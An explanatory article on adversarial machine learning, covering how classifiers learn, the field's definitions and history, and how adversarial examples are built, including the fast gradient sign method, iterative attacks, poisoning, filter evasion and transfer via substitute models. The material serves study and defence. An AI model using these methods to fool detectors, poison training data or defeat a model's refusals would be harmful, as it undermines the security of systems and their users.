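# Adversarial machine learning: the term, its scope, and the comparison with optical illusions

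## How a model is trained to tell classes apart

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn from data, and of defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions altered images that made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes. People who explain the field to outsiders often call such inputs optical illusions for machines. The attacks and the comparison both concern models that have learned to sort inputs into classes, so it helps to know first how a model learns to do this when nobody is trying to fool it.

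### From an input to a decision

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. Programmers can write the rules by hand, but Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of a standard textbook on language processing, point out that such rules are fragile when the data change, and that the clues in an input interact in ways that are hard to foresee. The usual method is therefore supervised learning. People collect examples and mark each with its correct class, called a label, and an algorithm then fits a model to these labelled examples, called the training set.

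The model works on numbers, called features, each of which records one property of the input. For a film review a feature might be the count of favourable words; for an image the simplest features are the brightness values of the pixels. A linear classifier, the plainest kind, has one weight for each feature. A positive weight makes the feature count in favour of a class and a negative weight makes it count against. The classifier multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the results and adds one further constant, the bias, to get a score:

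z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The weights and the bias are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The score can be any number at all, so a second step squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1, where it can serve as a probability. The logistic function does this:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Large positive scores give probabilities near 1, and large negative scores give probabilities near 0. This model is called logistic regression.

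Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a short review in which the reviewer calls a film hokey and its writing second-rate, then praises the cast and the music. The review's three favourable words have a weight of +2.5 each, and its two unfavourable words have a weight of −5.0 each. Four features with smaller weights, including the length of the text, and a bias of 0.1 bring the score to 0.833, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. Since this is above 0.5, the classifier labels the review positive.

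The inputs for which the probability is exactly 0.5 form the decision boundary. In a linear classifier, these are the inputs with a score of zero. With two features they form a straight line, and with thousands of features the same arithmetic gives a flat surface in a higher-dimensional space. An input's label depends only on which side of the boundary it is on, however close to the boundary it lies.

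### Loss and gradient descent

To find the weights, the designer needs a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on one example, called the loss. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If the model gave the film review a 0.70 probability of being positive and the review is positive, the loss is −log 0.70, or about 0.36. If the correct label is negative, the model gave the correct class a probability of only 0.30, and the loss rises to about 1.2. The loss is 0 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

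Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average of this loss over the training set as small as possible:

minimise over θ:  (1/m) Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here θ stands for all the parameters, m is the number of training examples, xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and label of the i-th example, f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output, and L is the loss. Every example has equal weight in the average, so a few rare inputs on which the model does very badly barely change it. Inputs missing from the training set do not affect it at all.

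The standard way to lower the average loss is gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in which a small change raises a quantity fastest, so the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, moves the parameters a small step the opposite way, and repeats. For logistic regression the calculation is short, because the slope for each weight is the predicted probability minus the correct answer (1 or 0), multiplied by the value of that weight's feature.

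Jurafsky and Martin take one such step on a review whose correct label is positive, using two features, the number of favourable words (three) and the number of unfavourable words (two). All parameters begin at zero, so the model's probability is 0.5 and its error is −0.5. The slopes are −1.5 and −1.0 for the two weights and −0.5 for the bias. With a step size of 0.1, the new values are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The score for the same review rises from 0 to 0.70, the probability rises to about 0.67, and the loss drops from 0.69 to about 0.40. The step has also wrongly given *unfavourable* words a positive weight, because a model learns about a feature only from the labels that accompany it in the training data, and the one example so far is positive. The weight will fall below zero only after training on negative reviews full of such words.

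For logistic regression, the loss has a single lowest point, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. Neural networks are also trained by using the gradient of the loss to take small steps, but without that guarantee. A neural network is roughly a stack of logistic regressions in which the outputs of one layer are the features of the next. Training adjusts the early layers along with the late ones, so designers no longer choose the features by hand, and the decision boundary can curve.

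A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is usually a very large neural network that predicts the next word of a text. This is also classification, where the input is the text so far and each word in the vocabulary is a class. The softmax function, which extends the logistic function to many classes, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. To write a passage, the system picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

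### A toy classifier

Later examples will use a deliberately simple image classifier. Its inputs are black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, so it has 10,000 features, each ranging from 0 for black to 1 for white. It is linear, has no bias, and separates dogs (positive scores) from cats (negative scores). Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

If a picture of a dog scores +2, the logistic function turns that score into a probability of 0.88 for the right class, and the loss is about 0.13. By the usual standards, the model has classified the picture correctly by a comfortable margin.

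The score of +2 comes out of very many very small contributions. Suppose that half the pixels have each sign. Then the score is one hundredth of the difference between the total brightness of the 5,000 "plus" pixels and that of the 5,000 "minus" pixels, and an average brightness of 0.52 in the first group against 0.48 in the second is enough to produce it. No single pixel matters much. Turning one "plus" pixel from white to black would lower the score from 2 to 1.99 and the probability by about a tenth of a percentage point. (What happens when somebody changes all the pixels at once, each by a little, belongs to the discussion of adversarial examples.)

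### Discriminative and generative models

The toy classifier has 10,000 weights that put most dogs on one side of a surface and most cats on the other, but they don't describe what a dog is. This is typical of classifiers. Models that learn only to separate the classes are called discriminative. A generative model, in the sense used here, learns how the inputs in each class arise and classifies a new input by computing which class is more likely to have produced it.

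*Logistic Regression* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), an earlier draft of their chapter, illustrates the difference between generative and discriminative models with a training set in which all the dogs wear collars and none of the cats do. A generative model would have to learn what dogs and cats look like, well enough in principle to draw one. A discriminative model can reach a very low loss by using the collar alone. It would then label a cat with a collar as a dog, and training would not have penalized this error because the training set contained no cats with collars.

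*Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) gives the contrast in symbols. Logistic regression directly estimates P(y | x), the probability of the class given the features. Naive Bayes, the textbook generative classifier, estimates the joint probability P(x, y) and uses Bayes' rule to get P(y | x). To make estimating the joint probability manageable, it assumes that the features are independent of one another, which is usually false. Logistic regression doesn't need this assumption, but it does assume a particular formula for the odds.

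Large modern data sets give designers a good reason to prefer discriminative learning. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared the two methods as the training set grew. They found that discriminative learning has the lower error with enough training data, but that a generative classifier may approach its own, higher error limit much faster and so can do better when data are scarce. Vassilev and colleagues note that most predictive AI models are discriminative and "learn only a decision boundary". Their examples include logistic regression and the convolutional neural networks long used for images.

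The definitions do not imply that a generative classifier is safe from attack. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows that naive Bayes, computed in logarithms, reduces to a weighted sum of the features. Its boundary is therefore as flat as that of logistic regression, and the two differ only in how they arrive at the weights. The word "generative" is also used more loosely in "generative AI", which covers systems that produce text or images whether or not anyone uses them to classify.

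### What test accuracy can forecast

A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on the training set is weak evidence that it will classify new examples correctly. Designers therefore hold back some labelled examples as a test set and count how many the finished model gets right. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

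Using a test set to estimate how a model will do on new examples relies on the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption that the training and test examples all come independently from the same distribution. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes the training error, which is the average loss over the examples in hand, from the generalization error, which is the average loss the model would have over an endless stream of new examples from the same source. Nobody can compute the generalization error, but a test set, like a poll, is a random sample, so the share of mistakes on it estimates the share the model will make on new examples.

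According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, about 10,000 test examples are enough to be 95 per cent confident that the measured error lies within one percentage point of the true error. A stricter calculation that does not assume a very large sample gives about 15,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. These figures assume that the designers chose the model without using the test set. If they keep adjusting the model to do better on the same examples, the measured error is no longer a fair estimate of the true error.

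A model's results on one distribution imply nothing about its results on another without an assumption about how the two are related. This is a problem even when nobody intends harm, because test sets tend to contain tidy, typical pictures, while people take odd ones with their phones. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on the security of machine learning, describes a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag. A state-of-the-art vision model of the time gave it a single tag, "material". Goodfellow's family could tell that it was fruit, though they were not certain it was an apple.

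Goodfellow names two ways an attacker can break the i.i.d. assumption after a model is trained, one for each part of the assumption. The first is to deliberately send unusual inputs, so that the examples are no longer identically distributed. His example is a stop sign that researchers altered so that a classifier would misread it. Such a sign would almost never appear in ordinary traffic, so accuracy measured on ordinary signs does not show how the model will classify it.

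The second way is to send one misclassified input repeatedly, which breaks independence. Goodfellow calls this a "test set attack", and it doesn't require an unusual input. Suppose a filter really is right 99 per cent of the time. An opponent who submits ordinary inputs and can see the results will need about a hundred attempts, on average, to find one that the filter gets wrong. A classifier normally gives the same answer to the same input, so the opponent can then send that one a thousand times and get a thousand errors, when the test accuracy would predict about ten. Raising the accuracy to 99.9 per cent would lengthen the search to about a thousand attempts, but the opponent could still repeat the error once they found it.

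## What "adversarial machine learning" means and where the name came from

Adversarial machine learning studies the kind of opponent who looks for a filter's mistakes and then triggers one again. Researchers have not settled on one definition of the field. One useful definition, from a 2011 paper of the same name, begins with the defender, while another, from NIST's 2025 guide, begins with the attacker.

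### Two definitions

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) defines the field as "the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent". This definition puts the defender's techniques first. The paper compares security to chess, in which a player needs a good strategy and must also foresee the opponent's reply.

Taken alone, the sentence is too broad. It would cover a program that learns to play chess, as well as a virus scanner that catches viruses whose writers never considered the scanner. A little later, Huang and colleagues narrow the field to the design of learning algorithms that resist sophisticated attacks and the study of attackers' "capabilities and limitations". They mean attacks on the learner, such as planting examples from which a filter will later learn, or probing a filter for blind spots.

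Vassilev and colleagues write in their introduction that the field studies attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". Unlike the 2011 wording, this describes how an attack has to work. A learned rule is an estimate from examples, so it can be right on average and still be badly wrong on some inputs, and anyone who supplies some of the examples can influence the rule. Conventional programs have many other weaknesses, but they don't have these two.

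That sentence does not include defence, but in their summary Vassilev and colleagues say the field also covers the design of systems that can withstand attacks. With these additions, both definitions cover attacks that work through learning and defences against them, so their scope is nearly the same.

The remaining differences mostly reflect when each work was written. Huang and colleagues wrote about spam filters, virus detectors and network traffic monitors, which engineers retrain regularly on new data. Vassilev and colleagues also cover generative AI, including attempts to bypass the restrictions that developers place on a model to prevent its misuse. NIST intends to update the guide by Vassilev and colleagues as the field changes, but in November 2026 the guide's web page still offered the March 2025 edition. The only changes listed there were a corrected file in April 2025, with new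 author affiliations and better image descriptions, and a note in June about an error to fix in a future revision.

### Hard cases

Both definitions require a system that learns from data, an opponent with a goal, and an attack that succeeds because of what the system has learned or how it learns. Some cases at the edge of the field lack one of these.

Vassilev and colleagues place flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, outside the field. When a vision model labelled an apple in a mesh bag "material", nobody was trying to fool it, so the error was not adversarial. The distinction depends on somebody's purpose, and the picture may be the same in both cases. If a smuggler learned that a customs scanner could not recognise fruit in mesh bags and started packing fruit that way, the same mistake would be the result of an attack.

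Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. An example is an intruder who logs in to a company's server with a stolen administrator password and copies a model, since the intruder could have copied the payroll in the same way. If a rival instead sends the model thousands of inputs and uses its answers to train an imitation, the attack belongs to adversarial machine learning, because the answers reveal what the model has learned.

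If the intruder with the password tampers with the model's training data, the incident combines an ordinary break-in with a poisoning attack, the field's term for an attack that alters a model or its training data before anyone uses the model. Vassilev and colleagues also list control of a system's source code among the capabilities an attacker may have. This stretches their own definition, since a person who can rewrite a program's code can make it misbehave whether or not it uses machine learning.

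Attackers also use AI as a tool, but adversarial machine learning concerns attacks *on* AI. A hacker might ask a language model to find a flaw in a bank's ordinary payment software. That falls outside the field because the payment software was not trained on data, so there is no learning to exploit. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) made a similar distinction in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, reserving "attack" for an attack on a learner and using "intrusion" for a break-in to a computer system, including a system that a learned detector protects.

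In their terms, the hacker at the bank is attempting an intrusion. If the hacker also disguises the traffic so that the bank's learned detector classifies it as normal, the disguise is an attack on a learner. Any trick that gets the language model to help after it has refused is also an attack on a learner, since Vassilev and colleagues count attempts to defeat a model's restrictions as attacks.

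An attacker may also use machine learning against machine learning. Barreno and colleagues describe a January 2004 talk in which John Graham-Cumming presented an attack called "Bayes vs. Bayes". The attacker trains a second spam filter on the responses of the first and uses it to find words that will get spam past the first. This attack falls within the field because its target is a machine learning system, and it would still do so if the attacker had found the words by hand.

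### Malicious errors in theory

The oldest work on learning with an adversary did not assume a particular opponent. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model in which a learner sees random labelled examples and must find, with high probability, a rule that is nearly always right, whatever distribution the examples come from. A year later he allowed some of the examples to be wrong in the worst possible way. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (first version 1988, full version 1993), Kearns and Li worked out how many such examples a learner can tolerate.

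Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the correct rule and the internal state of the learner. Kearns and Li justify this extreme assumption by everyday faults. A teacher may make occasional mistakes, or transmission equipment may mangle data in ways that nobody can predict, and they did not want their results to depend on errors being well behaved. If r is the error rate that the learner must stay below, they proved that under very weak conditions

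share of malicious examples < r / (1 + r)

For a learner that must be at least 90 per cent accurate, r is 0.10 and the limit is one example in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

Their proof works by making two possible truths look the same, as an invented spam filter can illustrate. Suppose there are two possible rules that agree on most messages, but under one, lottery offers are spam and pharmacy offers are legitimate, while under the other it is the reverse. Whichever kind really is spam makes up 10 per cent of all genuine spam. If it is lottery offers, the adversary replaces one in eleven of the spam examples with a pharmacy offer. A tenth of the remaining, genuine examples are lottery offers, so each kind makes up one eleventh of the examples labelled "spam". If pharmacy offers are the real spam, the adversary inserts lottery offers instead, and the mixture is the same. The adversary alters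 the legitimate mail in a matching way. No learner can then tell which rule is true, however much data and computing power it has, and the wrong guess misses 10 per cent of the spam.

Random errors do far less damage. Kearns and Li note that when chance alone flips the labels, efficient algorithms for learning some kinds of rule can tolerate any error rate below one half. The gap between 9 per cent and nearly 50 per cent shows how much it matters whether somebody chooses the errors. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still starts from the same division between "benign" and "adversarial" noise, and traces malicious noise back to Valiant.

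### Spam filters

Spammers were the first opponents that researchers in this field studied closely. Naive Bayes filters worked well against spam at first, but spammers soon learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, distinguished this from the usual problem of data that drift over time. Methods for drifting data account for changes in the source of the data, but not for changes that depend on the classifier.

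They therefore treated classification as a game with costs and payoffs for both sides. The designer trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter. The spammer, who knows the filter completely, finds the cheapest set of changes that gets a message through, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. The designer foresees this and builds a second filter, which estimates how likely it is that each incoming message is a disguised version of another spam message and takes that into account when labeling it.

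Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481. The second filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. These results make the second filter look better than it is, because the simulated spammer followed exactly the strategy its designers had assumed. In a version of the game with many rounds of added words, the two sides never reached a stable position. Words that helped the spammer in one round stopped working in the next, then worked again once the filter no longer counted them as suspicious.

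In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that real spammers do not know the filter. Their attacker can only send messages to a test account behind the filter and see which ones arrive. The attacker starts with a message that gets through and changes it step by step toward the spam they want to send. Each step removes one difference between the two messages or replaces two differences with one, and the attacker keeps the step only if the filter still accepts the result. For linear filters whose features record only whether a word is present, Lowd and Meek proved that the final message differs from the desired spam by at most twice the minimum number of changes needed to get past the filter.

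In practice it did better than that. Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of linear filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. The attacker never found a usable starting point in between a sixth and just over a quarter of the runs, depending on the filter. In the rest, more than half of the disguises came within 17 per cent of the minimum, and the worst was 50 per cent above it. Against the naive Bayes filter, the median attack took about 25,000 test messages with a list of 1,000 common words, and about 261,000 with a dictionary of 23,000. Lowd and Meek said that they had not designed their algorithms to limit the number of test messages, and that a spammer who knew the subject could manage with far fewer. They conceded that solving a spammer's problems might seem counterproductive, but argued that designers cannot fix weaknesses they have not found.

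Barreno and colleagues widened the question in 2006 from spam to any system that learns, including one whose training an attacker can influence. They drew up the first broad classification of attacks and suggested defences, which they called speculative. They also calculated what one attack would cost. Their example is a simple detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of the normal data, accepts whatever falls inside, and retrains on everything it has accepted. An attacker can drag the sphere towards a harmful input by planting points at its edge. If the detector began with N honest points and receives no more of them, moving the sphere by D times its radius takes at least

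N × (eᴰ − 1)

planted points. With 1,000 honest points, that is about 1,700 for a shift of one radius and about 19,000 for a shift of three. Results of this sort are what the word "limitations" in the 2011 definition refers to. Even an attacker who supplies all the new data has to pay steeply for distance.

### How the name settled

For several years, researchers used different names for the subject. Dalvi and colleagues used the term "adversarial classification", and Lowd and Meek used "adversarial learning". In 2007 NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held a workshop on "Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security", and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* followed. *The Security of Machine Learning*, a later paper by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, used "secure learning" for algorithms that perform well under adversarial conditions.

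Much of this work came from one group at the University of California, Berkeley. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that an attacker who controls only 1 per cent of the training messages can make SpamBayes, a widely used filter, useless. Vassilev and colleagues count this among the first poisoning attacks, after a 2006 attack on software that learns to recognise computer worms.

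J. D. Tygar, a member of the Berkeley group, gave an invited talk on "Adversarial Machine Learning" in 2010 at AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security. Huang, Tygar and colleagues expanded the talk into their 2011 paper. They described the field as "emerging", although by then it included seven years of work on spam filters and more than twenty years of theory.

### Whether the field began in 2014

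Far more people began studying the subject after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks, neural networks with many layers, misclassify photographs after changes that people can barely see. These altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) counted more than 150 papers on the subject in two years. Vassilev and colleagues reported that by July 2024 the preprint server arXiv held more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning from 2021 onwards.

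Many of the newcomers wrote as though the field had begun with deep networks. Biggio and Roli call this the main misconception about the field. They don't cite anyone who says it began in 2014, but infer the belief from what recent papers discuss and leave out. They cite the work on spam filters, the 2006 classification, the workshops and the journal issue as evidence against it. They also argue that researchers on deep networks rediscovered methods the older field already had, such as building an attack on a substitute model when the attacker can't access the real one.

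Their most telling evidence concerns nonlinear classifiers, which have curved boundaries. Researchers knew before 2010 that linear classifiers were easy to evade, but many hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025 per cent of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and they credited the detector's complicated boundary. Biggio and Roli reply that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. Also in 2013, Biggio and other colleagues evaded nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks, by following the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input, which shows how to change each feature to the greatest effect. The attack also worked on images of handwritten digits. Šrndić and Laskov later used it and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable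 too.

Biggio and Roli have a stake in this argument because several of the neglected papers are their own, but the publication dates support them. Their claim that the field began with the work of Dalvi and colleagues in August 2004 is less secure, since Graham-Cumming had given his talk seven months earlier and Valiant had put an adversary into the theory of learning nearly twenty years earlier. They also mention an earlier demonstration that fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material can fool recognition systems. That demonstration probably doesn't belong to the field, because a good enough copy of a finger should also fool a system that follows hand-written rules. The study of real opponents who evade deployed classifiers can fairly be dated to 2004, the theory of malicious errors to 1985, and the arrival of deep learning in the field to 2014.

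Work on deep learning brought a new purpose and an unexpected result. Biggio and his colleagues had started from security, where somebody wants to get past the detector. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks learn, and had no attacker in mind. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer. They expected to see a different background or a visibly altered object, but the changes were almost imperceptible, even to a person comparing the image with the original. In the earlier work on spam, anyone who opened the message could see the words the spammer had added.

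## Adversarial examples: how they are made and what counts as one

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used the gradient of the loss, which also drives training, to find their almost invisible changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reduced the calculation to a single step, which is the easiest version to follow.

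### From gradient to perturbation

Training changes a model's parameters to lower the loss on fixed examples, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The attacker therefore needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. For a neural network, a computer can calculate all these rates in one backward pass through the layers, much as it does in training.

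The attacker also needs a limit, since otherwise the best attack would be to swap the picture for a different one. Goodfellow and colleagues limit the change to each pixel and call the limit ε (epsilon). The attacker then brightens a pixel by ε if its slope is positive and darkens it by ε if its slope is negative. It makes no difference how steep the slope is. A pixel with a gentle slope still adds a little to the loss, and using it takes nothing away from what the attacker may do to the others. In symbols:

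x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(x; θ), y ) )

Here ∇ₓ L is the list of slopes, y is the correct label, and the sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1. The part added to x is the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the "fast gradient sign method".

Their best-known demonstration starts with a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, labelled it "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. They then perturbed the photograph with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in brightness that an 8-bit image can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

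The single step assumes that the slopes stay the same as the picture changes, which is only roughly true of a neural network. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, took many smaller steps and recalculated the slopes after each one:

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L( f(xₖ; θ), y ) ) )

The step size is α. The clip function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the range between black and white. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 and took 20 steps when ε was 16.

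Both formulas push the picture away from its correct label without targeting a particular wrong one. With a thousand classes, the result can be a minor error, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. An attacker who wants a particular label instead lowers the loss for that label, by subtracting the gradient where the formulas above add it. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the label with the lowest predicted probability, which can cause a dog to be classified as an aeroplane.

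They compared the methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. A single step with an ε of only 2 halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a strong network of the time. Raising ε to 32 barely improved the one-step attack. By 128, accuracy was close to zero, but people could not recognise the pictures either. The repeated steps towards the least likely label made the network misclassify most images even at small ε.

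### Why many small changes add up

The toy classifier of dogs and cats shows what makes these attacks powerful. For logistic regression, the slope for each pixel is the predicted probability minus the correct answer, multiplied by that pixel's weight. The dog picture has a predicted probability of 0.88 and a correct answer of 1, so the slope is about −0.0012 for each "plus" pixel and +0.0012 for each "minus" pixel. The attacker therefore darkens the "plus" pixels and brightens the "minus" pixels.

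Suppose ε is 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and that no pixel is too close to black or white to move that far. Each pixel changes the score by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, but all 10,000 push it the same way:

0.05 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 5

The score falls from +2 to −3, the probability of "dog" falls from 0.88 to about 0.05, and the loss rises from 0.13 to about 3. The classifier now labels the picture a cat with 95 per cent confidence.

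Now suppose someone tosses a coin for each pixel to decide whether to brighten or darken it by 0.05. Each change still moves the score by 0.0005, but about half raise it and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The sum of many independent random changes grows only with the square root of their number, which is 100 for 10,000 pixels, so the score typically moves by about 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05. This changes the probability by half a percentage point. Moving the score by 2 this way would take random changes twice as large as the whole range from black to white.

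In general, if there are n features whose weights have an average size of m, the attacker can move the score by ε × m × n. Random changes typically move it by about ε × m × √n if the weights are similar in size. The attacker can therefore move the score about √n times as far, even though the limit on each feature stays the same. That is 10 times as far with 100 features, 100 times with 10,000, and nearly 400 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 features. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that this result seems strange because people live in three dimensions and have no experience of small effects adding up over hundreds of dimensions.

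The attacker also exploits the classifier's need to combine weak evidence from many pixels. The dog's score of +2 comes from pixels that lean towards "dog" by an average of only 0.02. Ordinary differences between pictures would hide such a faint signal in a few pixels, but across 10,000 it becomes reliable enough to classify by. Anyone who can change every pixel's value by 0.02 can cancel it.

Real classifiers fail in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6 per cent of them wrong. With an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99 per cent. For a linear model, no other perturbation within the limit does more damage than this single step. A deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of the images made to fool it, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A change of 0.25 is easy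 to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that each pixel in these images means roughly "ink" or "no ink", and that people can easily read the altered digits.

Szegedy and colleagues compared calculated perturbations with random noise on the same kind of digits. When they added so much noise that the digits were hardly readable, about half were still labeled correctly. Calculated perturbations about one sixteenth as large caused an error every time.

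Goodfellow and colleagues think deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples for the same reason linear models are, since designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. This is one of several explanations.

### Two discoveries in 2013

Szegedy and colleagues had asked a slightly different question from the one that the one-step method answers. They did not set a limit and look for the worst error within it. They chose a wrong label, l, and looked for the smallest perturbation, r, that would produce it:

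minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Solving this exactly for a deep network is impractical, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the label l, and adjusted the weighting to find a small perturbation that still produced the label.

They found such a perturbation for every network they studied and every image they tried. In one figure, AlexNet, an influential photograph classifier from 2012, labels randomly chosen pictures correctly but labels the altered copy of each one "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in brightness.

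Security researchers published a gradient attack in the same year, but they defined the problem differently. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), the online copy of a 2013 paper, Biggio, Corona and colleagues describe an attacker who can change an input only up to a fixed limit and wants the most confident mistake possible within it. They reasoned that a designer could stop an input that only just crosses the decision boundary by moving the boundary slightly. Goodfellow regards their discovery and Szegedy's as concurrent. The paper by Biggio and colleagues came out first, but Goodfellow has an email from 2012 that mentions Szegedy's work.

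Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors that identified malicious PDF files by how often each of about 100 keywords appeared. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one can corrupt the file, so they only let the attacker raise the counts. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Their output was so flat in places that the gradient was close to zero, so the attack had no direction to follow and stopped. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files, and the attack worked far more often. When they altered a handwritten 3 without this term, the classifier took it for a 7 although it looked little like one. Adding the term made the digit look like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

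### Transfer from one model to another

All these calculations need the model's parameters, which a company can keep secret. Secrecy gives only limited protection, because an adversarial example made for one model often works on another. Researchers call this transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether images altered to fool one network would also fool others. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into halves and trained separate networks on each. They then made the smallest perturbations that fooled a network trained on the first half and showed the altered digits to other networks. A network of the same design trained on the second half misclassified 5.9 per cent of them, compared with 2.1 per cent of unaltered digits. A network of a different design, also trained on the first half, misclassified 26.2 per cent of the altered digits.

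These effects are modest, but Szegedy and colleagues then enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their direction. The error rose to 43 per cent for the network trained on the other half and to 98 per cent for the network of a different design. Random noise of the same size kept both error rates below 3 per cent. The smallest perturbation that fools one model only just crosses that model's decision boundary, so it may fall short of another's, while a larger step in the same direction crosses both.

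Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this happens because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that raises the loss of one tends to raise the loss of others. They tested a linear classifier on adversarial examples that had fooled a deep network. When the linear classifier also made a mistake, it gave the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6 per cent of the time. When a third model, whose output depends on how close an input is to learned reference points, made a mistake, it matched the deep network's answer only 54.3 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that shared linear behaviour accounts for much of the transfer but not all of it.

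Results on digits may overstate how well the smallest perturbations transfer between models that classify photographs. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) found relatively little transfer between deep networks on ImageNet. An attacker can make transfer more likely by making images that fool several models at once. Goodfellow reproduces an experiment in which Liu and colleagues built images to fool four photograph classifiers and tested them on a fifth. The fifth classifier's accuracy was between 0 and 6 per cent, depending on which of the five was left out. The changes were about 17 brightness steps per pixel, larger than in the panda example.

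An attacker who can send inputs to the secret model can use its answers as labels to train a substitute. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes for their PDF detectors on only 100 files, and their attacks succeeded almost as often as with full knowledge of the detectors. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post by Goodfellow and five others, points out that a company gains little by returning only a label and hiding the probabilities, because the attacker can calculate gradients on the substitute.

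### Printed photographs and road signs

Until 2016, work on adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that the attacker could feed exact pixel values into the model. A robot or a phone sees the world through a camera, which might blur such fine changes away. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing ordinary and adversarial images on an office printer and photographing the pages with a phone. They deliberately did not control the lighting, angle or distance with any care, although they held the camera roughly straight in normal indoor light. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. With an ε of 16, Inception v3 gave the right label to these shares of the images:

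| Method | Adversarial, as files | Adversarial, photographed | Ordinary, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Repeated steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Repeated steps to the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

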